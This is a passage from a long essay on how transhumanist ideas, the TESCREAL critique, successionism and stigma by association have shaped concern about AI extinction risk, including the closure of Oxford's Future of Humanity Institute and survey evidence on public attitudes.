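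The likelihood of extinction therefore matters a great deal. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Some were presumably thinking of futures in which people survive without power, so a 10% answer does not imply 800 million expected deaths. The answers are also guesses rather than measurements. Still, it is hard to believe that more than half the people who present papers at AI conferences are transhumanists.

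Sceptics can also dispute the probability of extinction without discussing anyone's values. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper, challenges leading arguments that AI threatens human existence and considers the implications for longtermism. Many longtermists name AI as the leading existential risk of this century. If they are wrong, the case for putting the far future first is weaker, and poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes. The case for longtermism may therefore rely on AI being dangerous more than concern about AI relies on longtermism.

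### When transhumanist values change the answer

Cremer and Kemp accept that people with other moral views can care about extinction, for instance because they feel obligations to future generations. They object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they consider the field's original and most influential. It combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. On this approach, a technologically mature future could contain enormous value, failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and people have an overwhelming duty to prevent that failure. They present this as an ideal type and don't claim that every researcher believes all of it.

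Cremer and Kemp have some evidence that few people accept transhumanist premises. In a survey of philosophers, only 23.6% identified as consequentialists, a category that includes utilitarians and others. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were male, and the median age of respondents was in the early thirties. The association's figures describe only people who had joined it, and Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many other people would accept transhumanist premises if asked.

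Transhumanist values make the biggest difference when preventing extinction would also prevent a posthuman future. Suppose a government must either ban superintelligent AI forever or let companies build it, with a 10% chance that it kills everyone. Someone who counts only people alive today would have to weigh the 800 million expected deaths that the ban avoids against the lives that AI might save through better medicine. Someone who thinks losing the posthuman future is as bad as extinction should choose to build the AI, because the ban makes a disaster certain and building it carries only a 10% risk of one. If other effects are ignored, so should anyone who thinks a permanent ban is more than a tenth as bad as extinction.

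A temporary pause is different. In a 2003 paper on "astronomical waste", Bostrom calculated that a vast number of potential lives would be lost for every second that space colonisation was delayed. But he concluded that utilitarians should care much more about the risk of never colonising space at all. If a colonised future lasted a billion years, reducing that risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years, so a century's delay would easily be justified. A transhumanist who mainly hopes to live long enough to become posthuman might still object, since they would probably die before the century was over.

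Transhumanist values can therefore support a long pause and oppose a permanent ban. People who fear extinction for ordinary reasons could accept either if it worked. Transhumanists and this second group may remain allies until somebody has to decide whether the pause should ever end.

Cremer and Kemp also worry about "response risk", the danger that people trying to prevent a catastrophe will cause one. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives some reason for this worry. He argued that if a country insisted on developing dangerous nanotechnology without adequate regulation, other countries might have a duty to attack it first. But he justified this by the need to prevent the destruction of humankind, and somebody with no interest in posthumans could reach the same conclusion. Brennan notes that governments have made similar calculations about nuclear weapons since 1945.

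### Arguments from where the concern came from

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on discrimination by AI systems, and Émile Torres coined TESCREAL, the best-known name for the values they oppose. They did so while Torres was editing a series about eugenics for the news site Truthdig, according to the site's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a discussion with both of them. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Brennan describes cosmism as a near-synonym for extropianism, whose followers want to settle space and create new kinds of mind.

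Gebru and Torres set out the full argument in a 2024 paper. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, an introduction from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, explains that they wanted to know why companies were spending so much to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do most things a person can. They trace much of the motivation to this bundle of ideologies, which they trace in turn to the eugenics movement. They also think its believers are drawn to both utopia and apocalypse. They argue that believers fear a technology powerful enough to create paradise could also destroy humanity, and that this fear makes them more determined to build it first.

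This claim concerns what drives the race to build AI, not every person in the field. According to Globaia's digest of the paper, many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and people associated with the ideologies don't all hold every view. Other critics have used the bundle more broadly. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some AI ethics researchers argue these ideologies undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people want. Some also suspect that elites worry about extinction because it is the only AI harm likely to reach them.

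Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, more specifically accuses effective altruism of being a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". She argues that transhumanists were losing credibility in the late 1990s because of their libertarian politics and boundless enthusiasm for technology. In 2002 James Hughes advised them to emphasise safety and fairness and to support government regulation. Some later presented their projects as charity. The Singularity Institute asked donors whether a small gift could do more good anywhere else, and Aubrey de Grey pointed out that more than 100,000 people die every day of causes that hardly ever kill the young.

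Gleiberman thinks warning about existential risk worked even better than promising to save lives. She calls this strategy inoculation, which means admitting a project's flaws early to protect it from attack. Transhumanists could sound cautious about superintelligent AI and biotechnology while still encouraging people to develop them. She finds that their practical aims, including space colonisation, human enhancement and digital minds, hardly changed.

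She is right that many of the people who warned about these technologies also wanted them, but a person can sincerely want nuclear power and fear a meltdown. Her account also fits the early history badly. Bostrom's first audiences for his list of disasters were nanotechnology enthusiasts and extropians, so he had no need to use it to make transhumanism respectable to them. Yudkowsky, one of the thinkers she names, now wants an indefinite pause in AI research. Someone covertly promoting the aims of people who hope AI will make them immortal would be unlikely to ask for that.

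The Trojan horse thesis also conflicts with the idea that concern about extinction depends on transhumanist values. If donors and officials accepted the warnings without noticing the transhumanism behind them, they didn't need transhumanist premises to take the warnings seriously.

Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh were among those who replied to the TESCREAL critique. Their 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, argued that Gebru and Torres had treated a complicated set of movements as a single reactionary plot. They wrote that each philosophy has a progressive wing that the critics ignore, and that condemning all the philosophies discourages people on the left from thinking about the future. They discussed the acronym again in a podcast interview, Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). Hughes runs IEET and has spent decades in the progressive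 wing, so he has a stake in the dispute. The communities also plainly share members, which critics can point out without alleging a conspiracy.

Brennan more usefully distinguishes the premises of a conversation from the beliefs of the people having it. A medieval peasant listening to American politicians would notice that Republicans and Democrats all assume that citizens should choose their leaders. Similarly, Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both assume that AI will transform the world and that minds descended from humanity should spread through space, although Andreessen thinks people will die if AI is delayed. The acronym can help an outsider understand the argument between them. But people can join that argument without accepting the whole bundle, and Brennan says it is not uncommon for effective altruists to worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism.

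Torres, one of transhumanism's fiercest opponents, is an even better example of someone who fears extinction but rejects transhumanism. In a passage that Brennan quotes, Torres wrote that technology is "far more likely to cause our extinction" than to save humanity from the eventual death of the sun. Torres wanted people to slow down technological innovation or stop it altogether, a remedy that Bostrom would classify as a crunch.

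Where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. An engineered virus could kill a billion people even if every early researcher of existential risk had been a eugenicist. Origins matter more when people have to trust somebody's judgement. Nobody can calculate the chance that AI will kill everyone, so the public relies partly on estimates from people who have studied the problem, and it is fair to ask whether enthusiasm for grand futures has distorted those estimates. The best check is to ask people outside transhumanist circles, as the 2024 survey did, though imperfectly.

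### Whose catastrophe counts

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, build on Gebru and Torres but focus mainly on who gets protected. They draw on Sylvia Wynter, a theorist who argued that the modern West treats the white, prosperous man as if he represented all of humanity. They suspect that AI safety researchers do something similar in calling extinction a catastrophe and racism a bias, since slavery and colonialism were catastrophes for the people who suffered them.

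Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the papers and overtook ethics research. Of the safety papers, 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

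Part of this result follows from the definitions. The models had to put each paper into exactly one category. Research on discrimination belonged to ethics, while safety covered misuse, loss of control and other catastrophic risks, so the safety category was unlikely to contain much about racism. Silva and Oduro have better evidence from the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. Most of these require extra precautions when a model could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or might escape human control, but set no threshold for racial discrimination. The NVIDIA and Cohere frameworks are exceptions.

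Transhumanism isn't needed to explain the neglect of present dangers. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance and answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Anyone who thinks extinction is close could say the same. But the argument applies to everything people care about, so it justifies neglecting discrimination only if work on discrimination gets in the way of preventing extinction.

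Still, the complaint points to a limit on how far the concern can spread, unrelated to posthumans. Bostrom originally classified genocide as a local disaster, outside the category he said deserved special attention. People whose families have lived through a genocide may not trust a field that begins by sorting disasters this way, even if they fear extinction as much as anyone.

### Whether humanity should be replaced

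In 2026 some people who worry about AI began attacking transhumanist and utilitarian values while arguing against successionism, the view that AI may rightly replace humanity, even if humans die out. The view has prominent supporters. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist". It also quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems with rewards, saying "we should not resist succession".

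Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argues in his AI Frontiers essay *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians are more dangerous than people like Page. Total utilitarians want to maximise well-being, whichever species enjoys it. If AIs could feel pleasure, and could produce more of it than humans from the same electricity, utilitarians would have reason to give them the resources. Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom that considers a compromise in which such AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans get the rest. He compares the human share to a terrarium, although one ten-thousandth of the galaxy would still contain at least ten million stars. His main worry is that nobody could guarantee even this share, and that utilitarians might risk human survival for the sake of happier machines.

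The essay gives little evidence of how many people would do so. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, offers only his own estimates, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive. Hendrycks also lists marriages, shared houses and links to effective altruism among people at AI companies, but concedes that possibly none of them favour extinction. A utilitarian could add that disliking a theory's conclusion doesn't refute it, since slave owners would have disliked being told to treat everyone's welfare equally.

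Hendrycks's point about the definition is stronger. He says the Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to intelligent life from Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans in particular. The replacement of humanity by happy AIs would be an hx-risk but not an x-risk. Bostrom's 2002 definition of a bang could also exclude this outcome, because a superintelligent machine built on Earth could count as intelligent life that originated here. Yet he listed a badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind among the bangs, which is closer to what most people fear than his definition is.

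In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that critics of successionism are still missing most of the problem. Many transhumanists reject replacement by separate machines but would welcome replacement by posthumans descended from people, perhaps through uploading or merging with AI. Others say that ordinary humans could live alongside posthumans. Torres considers this wildly implausible, because humans would be useless to their successors and would use up resources the successors wanted. On this view, people who promote posthumanity are promoting human extinction, whether they admit it or not.

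That conclusion confuses what people want with what might happen to them. Somebody who hopes for coexistence may be naive, but does not favour extinction. "Extinction" also has two meanings here. If everyone freely chose enhancement over several generations, *Homo sapiens* might disappear without anybody being killed, and the 80 million expected deaths in the earlier calculation would not apply. Torres's prediction about how posthumans would treat humans is more interesting. Torres rejects everything the transhumanists hope for, yet reaches nearly the same argument that AI safety researchers make about superintelligent AI, that beings far more capable than people might have no reason to keep them around.

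Opposition to successionism has given campaigners a way to present the danger to politicians. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity as "the natural next step in evolution". Legislators can be alarmed by that without valuing a posthuman future, and will probably be more alarmed if they find the idea repellent.

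## The cost of being associated with transhumanists

People can fear extinction without wanting to become posthuman, but many of them first heard about the danger from transhumanists. Stigma by association occurs when a person or claim loses credibility because of a link with a discredited group. It can make people less likely to accept even a sound argument, because hardly anyone has time to check every argument they hear.

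A professor who receives an email about existential risk has to decide whether to read it before she knows if it is any good, and the sender's reputation is the easiest clue to use. If the sender also hopes to be frozen after death and revived a century later, she may well delete the email. Ignoring people with several strange beliefs saves her a lot of time, but it occasionally makes her miss something true.

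Stigma can also silence people who have read the argument and agree with it. The professor might find the warning convincing but keep quiet so that her colleagues don't start to doubt her. The cryobiologists who left the cryonicists' advisory council under pressure from colleagues were in roughly this position. When a respected person decides not to pass the warning on, stigma reduces the number of people who hear it as well as the number who accept it.

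### What insiders said

Transhumanists knew they had an image problem. Bostrom had hoped to keep the World Transhumanist Association free of "cultishness", and he wrote openly about the movement's embarrassments in his history of it. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, an early figure who renamed himself FM-2030, listed plastic surgery, constant travel and a rejection of family values among the signs that a person was becoming "transhuman". Bostrom remarked that nobody had satisfactorily explained why a person with a nose job who "spends a lot of time on jet planes" was closer to posthumanity than anyone else. He also wrote that cryonics had acquired a reputation as "a macabre scam".

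In a 2004 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the Australian writer Russell Blackford described "the social stigma of being involved in the transhumanist movement". He had written sympathetically about AI, genetic engineering and life extension since about 1997, but after a brief period of enthusiasm he had declined to call himself a transhumanist. He was still somewhat uncomfortable with the word when he decided to support the movement openly.

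Part of Blackford's discomfort was that the movement seemed to appeal mainly to young white men with computers. In the association's own survey three years later, 90% of respondents were male, which suggests he was right that most members were men. But he thought eugenics was a much bigger problem. Many educated people connected any proposal to improve the human species with Nazi doctors and with the forced sterilisations carried out in North America. Blackford quoted the philosopher Walter Glannon, who rejected genetic enhancement because of this connection without, in Blackford's view, offering an argument. Blackford thought it was easy to show that this was guilt by association, but showing it did little good because Glannon could rely on his readers to share the assumption. Anyone who joined the movement risked looking "at best idiosyncratic and naive".

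Blackford wanted many more people to join the transhumanist movement, including prominent ones who would say publicly that they had joined. He pointed to the gay rights movement, which had become so large and visible that no Western government could sensibly try to stigmatise it. But the first prominent people to join face the most stigma, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to join first.

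Blackford's plan made sense for someone who wanted the public to accept human enhancement, but someone who only wants to prevent extinction can avoid the stigma more easily by not using the transhumanist name. His essay is about the drawbacks of joining the movement and doesn't discuss warnings of catastrophe. It is good evidence that the label put off professional people, but weaker evidence that it made them doubt what transhumanists told them about AI.

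### Bostrom in *The New Yorker*

By 2015 Bostrom was famous and still labelled a transhumanist. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a long profile for *The New Yorker*, Khatchadourian (2015) called him "arguably the leading transhumanist philosopher today". Khatchadourian thought Bostrom had earned this position by bringing order to ideas from a "half-crazy Internet ecosystem". The profile also described the vegetable smoothie Bostrom called his elixir and his ankle band with contact details for Alcor, the company that will freeze him when he dies.

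Bostrom blamed the subject's reputation for the shortage of serious research. He said that "cranks" had traditionally occupied the area and that academics didn't want to be confused with them. The profile gives some support for this. Jaron Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft, refused to treat the dispute over AI as a debate about technology, saying that "it is really about religion". The AI researchers on the sceptical panel of 2009 also hinted that they worried a sense of urgency lay behind their meeting and that the meeting might raise unfounded alarm. Khatchadourian attributes that urgency largely to transhumanists.

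But Bostrom reached respectable audiences despite the transhumanist label. *Superintelligence* was a bestseller, Bill Gates recommended it, and Bostrom spoke to a presidential commission in Washington and at the Royal Society in London. According to Ough, Bostrom also briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015.

The AI researchers who disagreed with Bostrom mostly said that the technology was too far away, an objection unrelated to cryonics. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, called it "eons away". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, mocked the fear of intelligent machines as a "Frankenstein complex", but thought that much of his disagreement with Bostrom was about timescales. Some researchers became more willing to listen when deep learning began to break records, although Bostrom was as much a transhumanist as before. For these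 researchers, disbelief in the technology was probably a bigger obstacle than stigma.

Transhumanism may even have helped him with engineers. At the Royal Society, he began by assuring AI researchers that it would be "tragic if machine intelligence were never developed to its full capacity". Someone who disliked technology couldn't have said that sincerely. People who have spent their careers trying to build AI may accept criticism more easily from someone who wants them to succeed.

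### New names

Some organisations reduced the association by changing their names. In December 2012 the Singularity Institute sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, which runs courses on new technology. Singularity University (2012) described the institute as moving towards research. The institute also agreed to give up its name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

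MIRI (2013) gave confusion between the two brands as the reason for the name change. But in the staff's market research, researchers had also said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The staff also noted that universities and research institutes tend to choose very general names, such as the Santa Fe Institute. They didn't mention transhumanism, so it would be a guess to say they were trying to distance themselves from it, but the change did remove a word closely associated with transhumanists.

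Muehlhauser, who later studied how cryonics and nanotechnology lost their scientific allies, was running the institute at the time. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits him with making it more professional and improving its relations with AI researchers. We can't tell how much the new name contributed to these improvements, because the institute also cut back its public outreach, handed its rationality training to another organisation and concentrated on mathematics. AI was also advancing quickly by then.

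In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom seems to have changed the tone of the old discussions more than their content. Khatchadourian thought the book's contribution was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the margins of academia. Bostrom wrote about the "control problem", the difficulty of making a superintelligent machine do what people want. He warned that many of his points were probably wrong, and added in a note, "I don't know which ones." Yet he also considered a distant future in which trillions of digital minds merge. Readers who disliked transhumanism could still find it in the book, but only after a lot of careful argument about machines.

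### An email from 1996

Adopting a new vocabulary didn't remove old messages. In 1996 Bostrom, then 23, joined a conversation on the extropians list about offensive ways of speaking and wrote that he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective" style. His example was "Blacks are more stupid than whites", which he said he liked and thought was true. He added that it didn't mean he disliked black people, but that most listeners would hear it as hatred, and he used a racial slur to illustrate this. By his own account, he apologised within a day.

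Torres found the email more than 25 years later. According to Ough, Bostrom learned that Torres was likely to publish it, so he published it himself on 9 January 2023 with an apology, which Sandberg posted on Twitter. Bostrom called the email disgusting and repudiated it completely. He also wrote that he was not an expert on whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups. Some of his colleagues disapproved of the apology, and a former member of the institute called it "insensitive". Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that a hateful form of eugenics lay behind longtermism.

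Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it didn't consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere.

Bostrom's reputation suffered because of an email he had written himself, but his colleagues suffered by association, and most of them had never posted to the extropians list. Ord had come to the institute through his interest in helping the world's poor, yet he now worked for a man whom critics were calling a eugenicist. Blackford had feared this connection in 2004, and opponents could now quote the email to support it.

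The episode also shows a drawback of developing a subject on a mailing list. The extropians could discuss ideas that no journal would have printed, but no editor stopped the worst of them, and the messages survived.

### Why Oxford closed the institute

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, eight months after the investigation ended. Ough's account makes it doubtful that the email caused the closure, because the trouble began years earlier.

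| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | A new chair takes over Oxford's philosophy faculty; staff at the institute say relations then got worse |
| Late 2020 | The university stops the institute from hiring |
| August 2021 | Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigns and criticises Bostrom's management |
| Late 2022 | FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the effective altruist donor Sam Bankman-Fried, collapses in a fraud scandal |
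| January 2023 | Bostrom publishes the 1996 email |
| April 2024 | The institute closes |

By June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size, partly for mundane reasons. The university criticised staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The two sides also valued different things. Niel Bowerman, once the institute's assistant director, said the philosophers wanted papers in prestigious journals, while his colleagues wanted "cool ideas that could improve the world".

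Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and said no when he asked whether the email had played a part. Oxford hasn't contradicted him, but its public statement gives no specific reason.

The philosophy faculty had another institute with very similar concerns. The Global Priorities Institute employed Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism and one of the best-known longtermists, and was still open when Bostrom's institute closed. Ough describes it as less zany and easier for academics to understand. Within four months, Oxford also announced a new laboratory in the same faculty for "big-picture thinking" about AI. One comparison can't prove much, but it suggests that the faculty could accept longtermism and speculation about AI, and objected more to how Bostrom's institute behaved.

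Even if the email wasn't the reason the institute closed, it may have contributed by making the institute harder to save. Senior staff had discussed moving to the physics faculty, joining a college or leaving the university. But Bostrom, the director, wasn't allowed to contact his colleagues during his suspension, and they say the university refused to discuss the institute's future with anyone but him.

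### When extra reach makes up for stigma

Even if transhumanists put some people off, they may reach so many others that concern about existential risk still grows overall. Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen, using illustrative rather than estimated numbers.

Suppose 1,000 people hear a warning from an ordinary scientist, and 200 of them accept it. A transhumanist community then spreads the same warning to 3,000 people, but the association with transhumanism halves the acceptance rate, from 20% to 10%. Now 300 people accept the warning, 100 more than before. If the association had cut the acceptance rate by three quarters, to 5%, only 150 people would have accepted it.

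If a community multiplies reach by r and the association cuts acceptance by a fraction d, the number of people convinced is multiplied by r(1 − d). The community helps only if this is greater than 1, which means d must be less than 1 − 1/r.

| Community multiplies reach by | It helps as long as the cut in acceptance is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
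| 10 | 90% |

Whether transhumanists help or hinder depends heavily on the audience. Around 2001 hardly anyone else was spreading a general warning about existential risk, so transhumanists could multiply its reach many times over, enough to outweigh a lot of stigma. AI researchers today can hear about the danger from their own colleagues, so transhumanists add little reach among them, and almost any stigma does more harm than good.

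The formula gives everyone equal weight, though a campaigner might rather reach one minister than a thousand readers. It also assumes that the original 1,000 people now hear the warning with the stigma attached. If they still hear it from the scientist, and only the 2,000 newcomers hear it from transhumanists, the community does no harm unless the scientist's audience finds out about the transhumanists.

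This suggests treating d as the product of k, the share of listeners who know about the association, and s, the fraction by which knowing about it cuts their acceptance. If 60% of officials know and this makes them 30% less likely to accept the warning, d is 18%. If only 2% of the public know, d can't be more than 2%, even if everyone who knows rejects the warning as a result.

### What surveys have measured

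A figure of 2% for the public may be roughly right. In early 2025 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with links to effective altruism, surveyed about 5,600 US adults. Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2025), in *Wave 2 of Pulse*, report that Bostrom's name was about as familiar as an invented one, which 1% or 2% of people claimed to recognise. About 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but only 1% or 2% could give even a rough idea of what it was. The survey also asked about "Globally Neutral Advocacy", an invented movement, and 8% said they had heard of it.

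These figures don't measure k directly, because someone could associate fear of AI with transhumanism through Elon Musk or Ray Kurzweil without having heard of Bostrom. But they make it unlikely that the movement's past puts off many ordinary Americans. People who had attended highly ranked universities were more likely to know about effective altruism, so k may be higher among officials and journalists.

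The same survey has the best available evidence on s, though for a different scandal. Among people who really knew about effective altruism, those who had also heard of FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from those who hadn't. Elsey warned that some people may have discovered effective altruism only because of FTX, so the gap doesn't show how much the scandal would change the minds of existing admirers. Even after the scandal, between 65% and 70% of those who knew about the movement viewed it favourably. The share of Americans who had heard of FTX also fell, from 19% to 16% in about half a year.

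People who want to reduce existential risk have long argued about whether to present their work as effective altruism, longtermism or just the prevention of particular disasters. In 2024, Rethink Priorities ran three pilot studies to find out what the public preferred. In one, about 2,100 Americans rated a set of names, their descriptions, or both. Longtermism did badly in all three cases, while "global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well.

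In one survey, about 1,200 British adults rated several ideas on a seven-point scale after seeing a name and description for each. AI safety averaged 6.00 and longtermism 4.75. The researchers estimated that 78% of people would rate AI safety higher if they had to compare the two. Longtermists put much of their effort into AI safety, so the gap suggests that the public likes much of what they do more than their reason for doing it, or at least more than the word for it.

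The remaining study covers a topic closer to transhumanism. About 1,400 Americans rated how much they liked movements devoted to various causes, after reading either a moderate or a more controversial description of each cause. Digital sentience, the possibility that future AIs might have feelings, was among the least popular causes under both descriptions. People liked it much less when the description mentioned promoting the "wellbeing of potential future digital minds" than when it mentioned research and regulation to reduce harm. Many were neutral, perhaps because they had never thought about it.

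None of the three studies tested the word "transhumanist". They also measured how much people liked an idea, not whether they believed a warning, so the gap between 6.00 and 4.75 can't be converted into a value for d. Each person in the British study rated several ideas at once, which invites comparisons that people rarely make in ordinary life. The researchers called the results preliminary.

An experiment on human enhancement comes closer to testing support for what transhumanists want, but it doesn't mention transhumanists. A working paper, *Human Enhancement Technologies* (2026), gave 5,556 Americans descriptions of imaginary technologies. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The demand for human enhancement technologies* (2026), about 53% said they would use the technology they read about. Describing it as enhancing people rather than restoring lost abilities reduced that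 share by about five percentage points, as much as severe side effects did. Around 28% would refuse however large the benefit. In 2016, the Pew Research Center found that majorities of US adults were more worried than enthusiastic about such technologies.

A drop of five points from 53 is a little under a tenth. If the transhumanist label had the same effect on warnings about extinction, a community would only have to reach about 10% more people to make up for it. But there is no particular reason to think the effects are the same, since people can refuse an implant and still believe its seller's warning about an asteroid.

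Researchers could fairly easily do a proper measurement of how a link to transhumanists affects whether people accept a warning about existential risk. They could show everyone the same warning, randomly tell each person that it came from either a transhumanist association or a group of physicists, and compare how many in each group accepted it. They would need to repeat this with AI researchers and officials, whose answers may differ from the public's. Without such an experiment, claims that the link is fatal or harmless are guesses.

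### Critics and the press in 2026

Critics still treat association with transhumanism as a reason for distrust. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Maréchal (2026) describes a "cult of AI" whose members expect to upload their minds and be succeeded by posthumans. Her main targets are Musk and other billionaires who want to build superintelligence quickly. But she also objects that people now treat it as settled that AI will transform the world, for better or worse, so readers who agree with her may trust both the promises and the warnings less.

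Maréchal complains that most political and media elites avoid confronting these beliefs because they seem too bizarre to discuss in polite company. Some of her peers in civil society told her that the acronym TESCREAL was also off-putting, and she offers to use other terms.

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, makes a similar complaint about the coverage that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, another researcher there, put the risk over the next ten years above 10%. Ball was dismayed that journalists hardly asked where such claims came from and assumed that the people making the technology knew best. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* replied only "Wow. Oh my god" when Geoffrey Hinton,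 who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable".

Torres thinks this is changing. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) welcomes a *New York Times* profile of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that discusses his involvement in effective altruism and rationalism and how Kurzweil and Yudkowsky shaped his thinking. Torres also mentions home-made magazines circulating in Seattle about the TESCREAL ideologies, and is setting up an institute to explain the dangers of these ideologies to newly elected progressives in Congress.

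Maréchal and Ball would like these ideas to lose credibility because of their origins, so their complaints are fairly good evidence that this hasn't happened much yet. Critics have some reason to exaggerate how much the press ignores them, but the *Newsnight* interview fits what they say. If Torres is right, k is now rising among people who read newspapers. Acceptance may not fall as a result, because readers may learn that Amodei once admired Kurzweil and not care.

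Ball's essay also describes an association with the AI industry, which may now matter more than the one with transhumanists. He argues that the industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity, and that its leaders present AI as dangerous because they believe only geniuses like themselves could have made it. A warning from inside an AI company can therefore sound like an advertisement, even though it has no obvious connection with cryonics. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Coxon also gave up his job, but Hubinger issued his warning while still working at Anthropic.

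## Splits within the movement and among people worried about risk

Hubinger warned about extinction and stayed at Anthropic, but some people who share his fears think researchers like him should resign. Transhumanists were already arguing in the 1990s about how far governments should control technology. Researchers who study AI's future dangers rarely work with those who study its present harms. Splits like these can slow the spread of concern by wasting supporters' time and confusing everyone else. They can also speed it up if each side reaches people who would not have listened to the other.

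### Extropians and democratic transhumanists

The first extropians were mostly libertarians. More's principles for them included "spontaneous order", Hayek's term for how markets and customs can organise people with nobody in charge. Tom Morrow, who started *Extropy* magazine with More, was a lawyer interested in replacing state law with rules supplied by competing private firms. People with these views tended to see government as an obstacle to longer lives and better minds.

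James Hughes, a sociologist who helped to run the World Transhumanist Association, set out a rival "democratic transhumanism" in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*. He wanted governments to check that enhancements were safe and then make them available to everyone, not only the rich. He expected the public to accept enhancement more readily on those terms.

The quarrel between libertarians and social democrats mattered for existential risk because markets supply too little safety from extinction, so somebody else has to provide it. Social democrats readily accept that governments should do this, while libertarians have to make an exception to their principles. Bostrom's 2002 paper went further than many libertarians would have liked, since it was prepared to let countries use force against a state that developed nanotechnology recklessly. An extropian who wanted a treaty on AI would first have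 had to persuade other extropians to accept a larger role for the state.

Some libertarians did make the exception. Yudkowsky, who leans libertarian, now wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. He seems to have decided that the danger was too great for his usual objections to apply, which someone can do without changing their other political views.

The split may even have helped the concern spread a little further. Thiel, a libertarian, paid for Yudkowsky's conference, while the French and German associations on Hughes's side of the movement offered to work with other groups on existential risk. A single organisation would have been unlikely to appeal to both. But the societies were so small that their internal politics can't have had much effect on what the wider public believed.

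### Two rules for dangerous technology

More's proactionary principle, proposed in 2004, created a more serious problem for people worried about extinction. It was his answer to the precautionary principle, under which regulators should act against a possible harm even before scientists have fully established it. More thought that regulators who did this ignored the harm they caused by delaying useful inventions. He wanted them to weigh the harm from a restriction as fully as the harm from the technology, keep restrictions in proportion to the likely harm, and deal with known threats before hypothetical ones.

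Bostrom's rule of thumb was to maximise the chance of avoiding existential disaster, although he admitted that it wouldn't fit every case.

The two rules can give opposite answers. Suppose a new technology would save a million lives a year for twenty years but has a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone. The expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive today are 8 million, and the technology would save 20 million. Someone who weighs costs against benefits, as More recommends, could reasonably go ahead. Under Bostrom's rule, only the effect on the chance of an existential disaster matters, so he would reject the technology unless it reduced other existential risks by more than one in a thousand.

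The gap narrows if More's follower also counts future generations, because the expected loss from extinction is then far larger than 20 million lives. It widens again if the follower takes seriously the advice to put known threats before hypothetical ones. Human extinction will always be hypothetical, because nobody would survive to confirm it. People can't learn from experience, as More trusted them to, if a disaster kills them all.

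Both men called themselves transhumanists and wanted the technologies. An official who asked what transhumanists thought about regulating AI could therefore have heard either that regulators were too timid or that humanity might not survive the century. That is bad for fidelity, since the official might reasonably conclude that the second claim was an eccentric minority view within an eccentric movement.

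### What transhumanists think about AI now

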